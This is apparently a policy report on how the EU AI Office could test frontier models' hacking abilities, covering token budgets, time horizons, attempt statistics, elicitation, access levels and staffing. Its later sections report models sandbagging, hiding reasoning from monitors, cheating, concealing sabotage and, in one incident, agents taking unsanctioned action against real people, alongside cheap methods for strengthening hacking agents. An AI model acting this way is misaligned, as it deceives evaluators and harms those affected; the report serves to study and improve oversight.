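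Low token budgets make tests cheaper and show what an attacker with little money could do. They also keep tests useful for longer, which is why UK AISI still used 2.5 million tokens for its long-term comparisons. It knew that this limit understated the newest models' ability, but it reported the limit next to the result. The AI Office could reasonably insist that every Model Report include the token budget and the curve of results up to that budget. If two developers used different budgets, the Office could then compare their models at the same number of tokens.

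The right maximum token budget depends on what attackers can afford. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This figure is very high with a tiny budget, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly into hopeless attempts. A sensible criminal would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A government intelligence service might spend far more, so testers who worry about states should set the maximum well above that.

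### The time horizon

Success rates on different tasks are hard to compare over the years, especially when testers replace old tasks with harder ones. The time horizon summarizes the results in one number, the length of task that a model can complete with a chosen probability. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, though the model may be much faster or slower.

METR introduced the method for software tasks, and others have applied it to hacking. Testers give a model many tasks of different lengths and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100 percent for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

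P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The number h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. Testers choose the values of h and β that best fit the successes and failures they observed.

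UK AISI uses a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. Setting P(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives h × 4^(−1/β). If a model's 50 percent horizon is one hour and β is 1, its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. Anyone comparing horizons therefore has to check which success rate the testers used.

Fitting the curve requires both short and long tasks, so *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* combines five sets of tasks, from single commands that take less than a minute to challenges that take many hours. If a model solves nearly every task, the data no longer show where its success begins to fall, and the estimate could be almost any large number. The human times are also uncertain, because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

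In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the newer rate almost sixfold. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

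UK AISI has since shown that the speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The institute did not convert this into a doubling time. If the doubling time at the low budget were still 4.7 months, a trend 60 percent steeper would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months. This is only a rough guide, because the 4.7-month and 60 percent estimates cover different periods.

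The horizon changed even more, rising for the best models from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when the institute described it in May, so unless the institute has since added longer ones, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. The increase is therefore more reliable than the exact figure.

Other groups have found similar rates of growth. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated that models' horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, but that figure is for a 50 percent success rate and a budget of two million tokens. UK AISI calculated from METR's results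 that horizons for software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

This makes rapid growth hard to dispute, and the AI Office could use the trend to plan when it will need harder tests. The horizon is less useful for judging a single model. A model with a 14-hour horizon can solve self-contained puzzles of that length, but it may still fail a five-hour attack on a monitored network.

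### How many attempts are enough

The later version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better at this range, because a model with a true success rate of 45 percent could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in the next.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a result is. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, has these limits:

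(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts the interval runs from 11 to 60 percent, and for 6 in 10 it runs from 31 to 83 percent. These intervals overlap widely, which can happen even when a difference is statistically significant, but a direct comparison of the two results with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

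UK AISI had other evidence that the later version was stronger, since it also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed. The average number of steps helps too, because it uses every attempt, including failures. But an official who saw only "30 percent" and "60 percent" would probably think the difference was much more certain than it is.

To plan a better comparison, testers decide how small a difference they want to detect and how often they are willing to miss it. Suppose the true rates are 30 and 60 percent, and the testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of attempts needed for each model is:

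n = (1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

The 0.45 is the average of the two rates, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detection. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 42 attempts use up to 4.2 billion tokens. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a range attempt of that length with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 42 attempts would cost about $3,600 per model, or $7,100 for both. According to The Decoder, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would raise the cost to about $18,000 per model.

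Smaller differences cost far more to detect. Testers would need about 356 attempts per model to distinguish a true success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent, the gap between the two best models in July. That would cost about $30,000 per model at Opus prices, or $150,000 at five times those prices. The Commission could afford this for a few important models but would have little reason to, because a model that takes over the network in 60 percent of attempts is about as much of a concern for a hospital as one that succeeds in 70 percent.

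Showing that a model cannot do something also takes many attempts. One genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack, but ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 28 percent, by the same Wilson formula. Even after fifty failures, the upper limit is about 7 percent, and at that rate a criminal who tried a hundred times would succeed about seven times on average. When a developer reports that its model never succeeded, the Office should therefore ask how many attempts the model made.

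Testers often run only a few attempts. In one later exercise, the AI Security Institute compared an existing range with a new one by running seven models a total of 122 times, an average of fewer than nine attempts per model on each range. The institute has also published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, according to a summary on its blog. This should save a lot of money on tasks that a model always or never solves.

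More attempts at The Last Ones make its result more precise, but they don't show how the model would do on a different network. A model's result on one range may depend on whether it happens to know a particular trick, and even a thousand attempts wouldn't correct for that. With a fixed budget, the AI Office would often learn more from ten attempts on each of five ranges than from fifty attempts on one, although it would have to build or borrow the other four.

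Vanschoren recommends testing in tiers, with expensive tests only for models that score above a threshold on cheap ones or that companies plan to use in high-risk areas. For hacking, the Office could start with capture-the-flag tasks at a large token budget and reserve its range attempts for the models that do well. Although these tasks are saturated, they would still be useful here because they only have to identify the strong models, not rank them.

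## Getting a model to show its full ability

Cheap tests can screen out weak models only if the models that fail them do so for lack of skill. A model may also fail a hacking task because it refused, had poor tools or deliberately underperformed, or because the test was faulty. Evaluators call the work of removing these other causes "elicitation".

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by nine government bodies, including the European Commission, in which several of these causes appeared together. Two openly released models attempted each of 79 fairly easy capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The testers searched the records for phrases such as "Timeout" and found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts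 failed because the instructions gave the wrong file name.

The models also got stuck in different ways. One gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs. The other rarely gave up, but in 55 percent of its attempts it kept restating the same plan. If a model gives up, testers might get more out of it by removing that option, but this wouldn't help a model that keeps repeating its plan. Testers can't tell from the score alone which problem a model has.

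### Removing refusals

Switching off a model's filters doesn't remove its training to decline harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, although it still helped with security tasks that could be used for either attack or defence.

Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards. It gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. OpenAI has let UK AISI test models with the cyber filters disabled. A tester who wants to measure capability should ask for a model without harmlessness training and with the cyber filters disabled.

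Some refusals are hard to recognise. When Meta tested its Code World Model on capture-the-flag tasks, the model sometimes described in general terms how to solve a task instead of using its tools to solve it, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It may have been unable or reluctant to do the task, or confused about what the testers wanted. Meta gave the model only basic command-line and Python tools, which it listed as a limitation. It rated the cyber risk "moderate" because the model did no better than other open models. That comparison may well be right, but it is weak evidence of the model's full ability.

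Testing without refusals is also dangerous. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Agents in the test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Before handing over an unrestricted model, developers can therefore reasonably ask how an evaluator will contain it.

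### Better tools and instructions

A model can only write text, so to hack anything it needs a harness, the software that runs its commands and returns the results. A good harness may also keep notes, divide up the work and provide specialised hacking tools. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compared published tests and found that in each, adding a harness made more difference than moving to the next generation of model. A regulator with a poor harness could underestimate a new model by more than a generation.

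Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI reported that the model was about as good as its predecessor o3 at capture-the-flag tasks and could not solve any of its cyber range scenarios unaided. The security firm XBOW then put GPT-5 into its hacking platform, where a coordinator directs a team of agents with tools designed for language models. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the platform's score on an internal benchmark rose from 55 percent with a mix of Anthropic and Google models to 79 percent with GPT-5. In a single run, the GPT-5 version found 70 percent of the flaws that the older version had found. The older version found only 23 percent of the flaws that the GPT-5 version had found.

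XBOW sells this platform, so it has an interest in showing that the platform matters. It also compared different models on the platform, not GPT-5 with and without the platform, so its figures don't show how much the tools added. But XBOW found GPT-5 much better than any model it had used before, including o3, which had helped it little. OpenAI's tests had shown no such improvement, though OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds because better tools could raise them.

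Irregular, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, judged it smarter than earlier models but not yet "a dependable offensive security tool". Irregular and XBOW may both be right if much of the dependability XBOW saw came from its platform. Criminals can build such platforms too, so a regulator needs to know what the model can do inside a good one.

More elaborate tools or instructions do not always help. *Cochise* (2026) reports that minimal harnesses can work well with the strongest models, while smaller models benefit from more structure. In the joint government exercise, one model solved 67.5 percent of the beginners' tasks with the ordinary prompt, but 62 percent when the testers told it to reason step by step and 62.8 percent when they gave it a worked example. The same model's average score fell by about 39 percent when the testers raised its temperature, which controls how random its output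 is, from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model was less sensitive to temperature.

When the testers removed the tool for running Python, both models usually found another way to run Python code. But on the beginners' tasks, one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other used 120 times as many. With a tight token budget, testers could easily mistake the effect of a missing tool for a lack of ability.

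Seah and colleagues suggest trying out settings for each model on a few representative tasks before the full test. This conflicts with the need to compare models under the same conditions. The AI Office could resolve this by testing every model with one standard harness, then testing each strong model again with a harness tuned to it. The standard results would show which model is better, and the tuned results would come closer to each model's limit. UK AISI says that its simple harness lowers the time horizons it measures. It also could not work out how much of the benefit of larger token budgets came from the harness and how much from the model.

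### What a little money can buy

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without expert help or a stronger model. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and tried five methods:

- letting the agent attempt a task several times;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite the task instructions after each failure;
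- training the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

The basic agent solved 58 percent of 36 beginners' tasks in one attempt. Rewriting the instructions improved its performance most. With eight hours of computing on a high-end chip, which cost less than $36, this method raised the success rate by more than 40 percent, which would put it above 81 percent. It worked better than repeating the task because the model could learn from its last failure.

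Part of this gain comes from counting several attempts instead of one. That is fair if an attacker can practise on a private copy of a program, but not if the target locks an account after a few wrong passwords. The model is also old and the tasks were easy. Still, training on 33 past successes was enough to improve the model's results on tasks it had not trained on.

Longer training can improve a model's results much more. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports results on CyberGym, where a model must find a flaw in real open-source software and write an input that triggers it. The three open models it tested used the same harness before and after training, so the gains didn't come from a change in tools.

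| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% |

The best of these models scored more than five times as high as the worst before training, but only 12 percentage points higher afterwards. A regulator that screened out the 35B model because it scored 9.75 percent would have missed how capable anyone with the right training data could make it. Still, training did not bring the open models level with the strongest closed ones, GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 85.6 percent and 83.1 percent.

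It is debatable whether such training reveals an ability or teaches a new one, though a model that improves greatly after one or two examples probably had most of the skill already. The distinction hardly matters for an open model, because an attacker can do the same training. For a closed model, a score after heavy training may overstate what customers can get the model to do, but it is a fair estimate of what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

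### Levels of access

Outside testers can use these methods only if the developer lets them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below it. The table adds the public product for comparison.

| Access | What testers get | What they can check | Main risk to the developer |
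|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model with its usual filters and usage limits | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary misuse | Very little |
| AL1, "black-box" | Versions without refusals or filters, versions saved during training, and the model's written reasoning | Whether refusals or filters caused a failure | Someone could misuse the unrestricted model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the testers' own data, control over sampling, and the probability of each token | Whether training brings out abilities that instructions did not | Testers could work out the model's size and design, or leak ways round its safeguards |
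| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal activity and to the signals used in training | Whether the model's internal activity points to hidden abilities | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

Further training is probably the most valuable addition at AL2 for hacking tests. Token probabilities are very useful for tests with short answers, because testers can see how close a model was to the right answer without asking it thousands of times. They are less informative about an attack that takes hundreds of commands, each of which depends on how the target responded to the last.

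The levels also cover what information the developer shares. At AL1 the developer provides the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and says whether its own tests gave conflicting results. At AL2 it describes its test methods in detail, and at AL3 it hands over full reports and records. Even a little information can save testers from a serious mistake. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement reveals almost no trade secrets, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

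Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give deeper access. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, and the developer's own staff must supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and testing on the developer's own servers, so that the weights don't leave them. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". OpenAI had already let outsiders train some of its models on their own data, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

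The Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues think the Code requires at least AL1, though companies could dispute this. The AI Office can go further in its own evaluations, since it may demand any level of access that the developer gives its employees.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means performing below true ability on a test. A model might do it on its own, or a developer might train it to. It can also arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to train away refusals but removes only the explicit ones, so the model attempts the task but still underperforms.

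In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

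But training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training failed as a way to detect sandbagging because some honest models improved too. This is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to accuse a developer of rigging a test, but less of one if it wants to know how well a model can hack, since it can train the model and use the higher score.

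The result may not carry over fully to hacking. The tests in the game had clear answers, and a stronger model supplied the examples. There may be no stronger model to supply examples for the most capable models, so human experts would have to write out correct attacks. A complete attack on a simulated network is far longer than an answer to a question. Training on examples from other kinds of test didn't work, so the experts would have to write examples close to the task being tested. Models that hold back on their own may also be harder to correct than models that researchers trained to hold back.

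The system cards of September 2026 contain no evidence that the newest models sandbag unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances in Mythos 5.1, but the company also found the model unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. These tests show only that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but they make a clean monitoring report weaker evidence against sandbagging than it was for earlier models.

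A model's written reasoning is still useful to testers. Forkast reported that in UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that read the model's reasoning were significantly more reliable than monitors that saw only its actions. In 76 percent of the cases where the model carried on with sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. A tester who saw only the commands and the final answer would miss that reasoning. However, when UK AISI studied cheating, it didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the models whose reasoning it could read often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing.

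### Models that know they are being tested

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would undermine safety research, it could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the results.

Hiding a test from a capable model is hard. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The institute had taken precautions against this. Capture-the-flag tasks are even easier to recognise as tests, because companies don't normally hide strings labelled as flags in their systems.

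Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but a falling count may mean either that the model notices tests less often or that it just writes about them less. OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after publication to emphasise that it had measured only the thoughts about grading and monitoring that the model wrote down. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

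If a model can tell that its hacking ability is being tested, this is mainly a problem when it scores low, because it might have tried harder against a real target.

A model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test may do so in both the developer's tests and the AI Office's. The two low scores would then look like independent confirmation, although they had the same cause. Developers are better placed to investigate because they can inspect the training data and compare versions from different stages of training. The Office can use tests that the developer has never seen, which helps most if the developer made the model underperform deliberately.

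### When testers can say "cannot"

Outside testers have often had much less than the 20 business days the Code treats as appropriate. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks testers can use their existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot build new tools or repeat failed tests.

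The sandbagging game gives a rough idea of how much work this takes. The searching team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or seven and a half working days for a team of four, and had prepared most of its methods beforehand. It only had to decide which models were holding back. An evaluator of hacking ability must also adapt a harness, run long attacks and read the records. Cheating adds to this work. Forkast reports that, because of cheating, METR considered none of its capability figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

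Twenty business days is therefore a reasonable minimum, provided that the testers have their tools and facilities ready on the first day. To justify the claim that a model cannot carry out a particular attack, they would also need:

- a version without refusal training or filters, and its full written reasoning;
- proof that the task works, for example because a person has completed it on the same machines;
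- a harness and settings that they have tuned on other tasks until the results stopped improving;
- further training on correct examples of similar attacks;
- enough attempts to make a low success rate unlikely, and a token budget beyond which more tokens no longer help.

UK AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" for the last of these. Wei and colleagues likewise want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and steps until results level off, and to show that this has happened.

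This list requires AL2, because AL1 doesn't include further training. With AL1 alone, testers can say only that they did not get the model to carry out the attack, which is a weaker claim. AL3 might add some assurance, but methods that look for deception inside a model still raise too many false alarms to justify requiring AL3 in general. Even with everything on the list, testers should state the date, the tools and the token budget, because someone may later get more out of the same model with a better harness.

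The AI Office doesn't need all this for every model. If a model completes the attack at AL1, it has shown the capability and the Office can stop there. If the model fails, the Office has a concrete reason to ask for further training and more time. The Office will usually test after release, so it can also take longer than evaluators who have to finish before a launch.

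## Test facilities, staff and money

A laboratory has to keep paying for its simulated networks, tools and trained staff between tests so that they are ready when a model arrives. The AI Office had a small technical team, some new outside contractors and almost no public record of testing models itself when its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

### What a laboratory needs

A regulator needs several cyber ranges. Someone must design each network, prove that a route through it exists, and replace it once it becomes too easy. A network can become too easy within months, as it did with The Last Ones.

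The laboratory also needs tasks that no developer has seen, and British government contracts give an idea of what these cost. In July 2025 UK AISI hired Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, as its partner for testing cyber and autonomous abilities. According to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, the contract had an initial estimated value of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid for it, 13 of them small or medium-sized, so a regulator with money should be able to find help. In October 2024 UK AISI had signed a £2.3 million contract, lasting just over five months, to run a fund for buying outside evaluations. The contract's stated aim was "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (Contracts Finder, 2025).

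At the prices UK AISI paid for Claude Opus, the computing power for ten attempts on each of five ranges would cost about $4,250 per model, or about $21,000 for a model five times as expensive. Testing thirty models a year would cost between about $130,000 and $640,000. To imitate a foreign intelligence service, a regulator might allow ten times as many tokens, which would cost roughly ten times as much. To test a published model, the regulator would also have to rent or buy the chips to run it.

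The cost of security is harder to estimate. Even if the Office tests on the developer's machines and never holds the weights, its testers have login details for a model that doesn't refuse hacking requests. So the Office has to decide who may use those details, record each use and be able to cut off access immediately. It also has to keep its test tasks secret, including from the developer whose machines it is using.

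People who understand both computer security and machine learning are the scarcest resource. A security expert can see that a model has found a promising flaw but may not know why the harness, the software that runs the model during the test, keeps losing track of its earlier work. A machine-learning engineer may fix that problem but not notice that the model cheated.

The Office might need about 11 such people for hacking tests alone. This rough estimate assumes that ten developers each release three models a year that need a full test, and that four people spend 20 business days on each model. With about 220 working days in a year, a team of four can test 11 models, so testing all 30 would take about 11 people. Quick screening tests would reduce the number of staff needed. Building new ranges and retesting updated models would increase it, perhaps by a lot.

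### How many people the AI Office has

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The other 100 or so worked on the Office's other duties, so the safety unit's headcount is the relevant figure for testing advanced models.

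Journalists have given slightly different staff counts for what is probably the same unit. Stan (2026) reported 36 people on 28 July 2026 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Soares counted 38 that month. The New York Times reported about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Staff join and leave, and some counts may leave out temporary staff. These differences hardly matter for the Office's ability to test models.

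On 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had more than 70 people by September, and the New York Times would probably not have reported 40. McNeil may have been describing the existing team, or recruits who had not yet started. Forkast reported that the Office was also seeking about 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. Some of those hired may not have started by December.

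The Office has grown considerably, though more slowly than planned. In early 2024 the Commission told member states that it had not counted on extra money for the Office in the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027, according to Euronews (2024). The Commission expected to transfer 20 people internally and attract 80 from elsewhere. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked where the money would come from and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. In May 2025 the Office had 100 full-time posts and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year, Euronews (2025) reported. By that autumn it had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by December, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have made about 160, but months later Virkkunen gave a figure of "more than 140", so the Office either hired fewer people than it wanted or lost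 some.

Hiring more staff may not give the AI Office more testers. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described a plan to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and manage a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems. The Office needs people for that work too, but few of them would test whether models can attack simulated networks.

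The Office's staff got some practice in July 2025, when they took part in the cyber strand of a joint testing exercise that Seah and colleagues described. The exercise was a good way to learn how easily a test can go wrong. But it used openly released models and easy tasks, so it gave participants no practice in guarding an unreleased model or running a long attack on a network.

The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, but the Panel's remit covers every large-scale risk from general-purpose models, and its members are advisers rather than permanent laboratory staff. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has a testing platform and commissioned Vanschoren's study of safety benchmarks. The Centre could help with methods and machines, but the Office would still have to find the specialists.

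### Buying tests from outside

The Commission is paying contractors to fill part of the gap. In May 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Five of its six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes. The sixth pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

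According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission's notice for the tender, contractors on the five risk lots have broadly the same tasks, though the amount of each varies by lot:

- They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds.
- They build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission.
- They fit existing public tests into the same framework.
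- They write a standard procedure and a reporting template.
- They carry out complex evaluations on request, such as attacks on safeguards or uplift studies with volunteers.
- They brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation methods.

For hacking, the thresholds could prove as useful as the private tools. The cyber contract should give the Office its own threshold to compare with those that developers set for themselves. The Office's threshold would not bind developers, but if a company's limit was much higher, an official could ask why.

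Three organisations have announced roles in this work. FAR.AI, the non-profit that took part in the sandbagging game, leads the group that won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners in the three-year project include SecureBio and SaferAI. FAR.AI will also attack models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, has the work on sociotechnical risks. Their announcements do not name the winners of the two lots that matter most for hacking, cyber offence and agent testing. Without those names, outsiders can't judge whether the contractors have the right skills or work for the companies they will test.

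The contracts also came late. FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened and six months before enforcement began. If the cyber contractor started at about the same time, it had half a year to agree on scenarios with the Office and build private tests for models that were improving every few months. It could build good capture-the-flag tasks in that time, but a set of realistic networks with working defences would be much harder.

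The €9 million budget is also not large for six lots over several years. An equal split would give each lot €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year if all the contracts last three years. The cyber and agent lots together would then get about €3 million, though the actual shares may differ. UK AISI's contract for cyber and autonomy tests alone may reach £5 million, and UK AISI has far more technical staff of its own. But the AI Office can use public tests for much of its screening, and €3 million would pay for a great many range attempts. Any shortage of money is more likely to limit the number and quality of the ranges than the number of attempts.

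### Pay and hiring rules

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | More than 140 in 2026 | About 250 in August 2025 |
| Technical capacity | Over 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | About 90 technical staff |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job postings, with very low tax | Above typical civil service pay |
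| Nationality | EU citizens, with possible exceptions | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |

Most of these figures come from Transformer, which took the funding figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The two sums may cover different periods and tasks, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. UK AISI has nearly twice as many people in total as the AI Office, but it is better to compare its 90 technical staff with the technical staff who make up most of an AI Office unit of about 40. On that basis, Britain has at least twice as many specialists, and possibly four times as many. They also don't have to spend time on Model Reports or on replies to companies' lawyers, because Britain has no equivalent law to enforce.

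AI companies pay far more than either body. Technical staff at the leading developers can earn over a million dollars a year. No regulator can match that, but the Office could hire faster. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that applicants had taken other jobs while waiting for the Commission to decide. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. At least two of its staff had left for UK AISI that year.

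The citizenship rule makes the search harder. Few specialists in this field are European, and many of those work in the United States or London. There is also political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule requires it. According to Euronews, the Commission has said that EU institutions may employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions. But when it chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton for a senior competition post, she withdrew after a backlash, including criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. An official who proposed an American to supervise tests of American AI models would probably expect a similar backlash.

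Contracts with FAR.AI and SecureBio, both American organisations, let the Commission get round this rule by paying for the work of people it would struggle to employ. This makes sense for biology, where SecureBio had already built tests for the US government. It is less consistent with the Commission's complaint that most leading evaluators are based outside Europe. The Office also needs enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor does poor work.

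CAISI also relies on outside help. SecureBio (2026) described its European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. CAISI has the advantage of recruiting in the country where most leading developers and many specialists are, but the Institute for Security and Technology worried about CAISI's capacity for mandatory testing.

If the AI Office paid every member of a 40-person unit $120,000, the salaries would come to $4.8 million a year. That is a small amount for the EU, and less than 1 percent of the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The EU could afford to double the unit, but it would be harder to find another 40 good people who are allowed to take the job and willing to move to Brussels.

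### Criticism and the Commission's reply

Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat in the European Parliament from the same German party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, called the Office "massively understaffed" about half a year before the rules for advanced models began to apply. It had around 85 employees, of whom only about 30 were working on the AI Act. Voss wanted more than 200 and pointed out that Britain's institute had over 150 people without having a law to enforce. In autumn 2026, after the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, he said on a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

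Others have asked for a smaller increase by a later date. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts urged the Commission to expand the team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement, but it also gave causes that more staff would not fix, including fears about European competitiveness and legal uncertainty over testing models before release.

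Virkkunen gave the figures for the safety unit in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament. He had asked, after the news about Claude Mythos Preview, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She added that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and cited the legal powers due in August.

This reply answers the complaint that the Office has no experts, but not the complaint that it can't test enough models. The Office needs available staff to make use of its legal access. On the rough calculation above, 11 people could give thirty models a full hacking test in a year, and a unit of 40 could in theory spare them. But the same unit also has to deal with biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Divided equally among the four risks in the Code, it has about ten people for each, and they also have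 to read the Model Reports with their six-monthly updates and follow up incidents such as the two break-ins.

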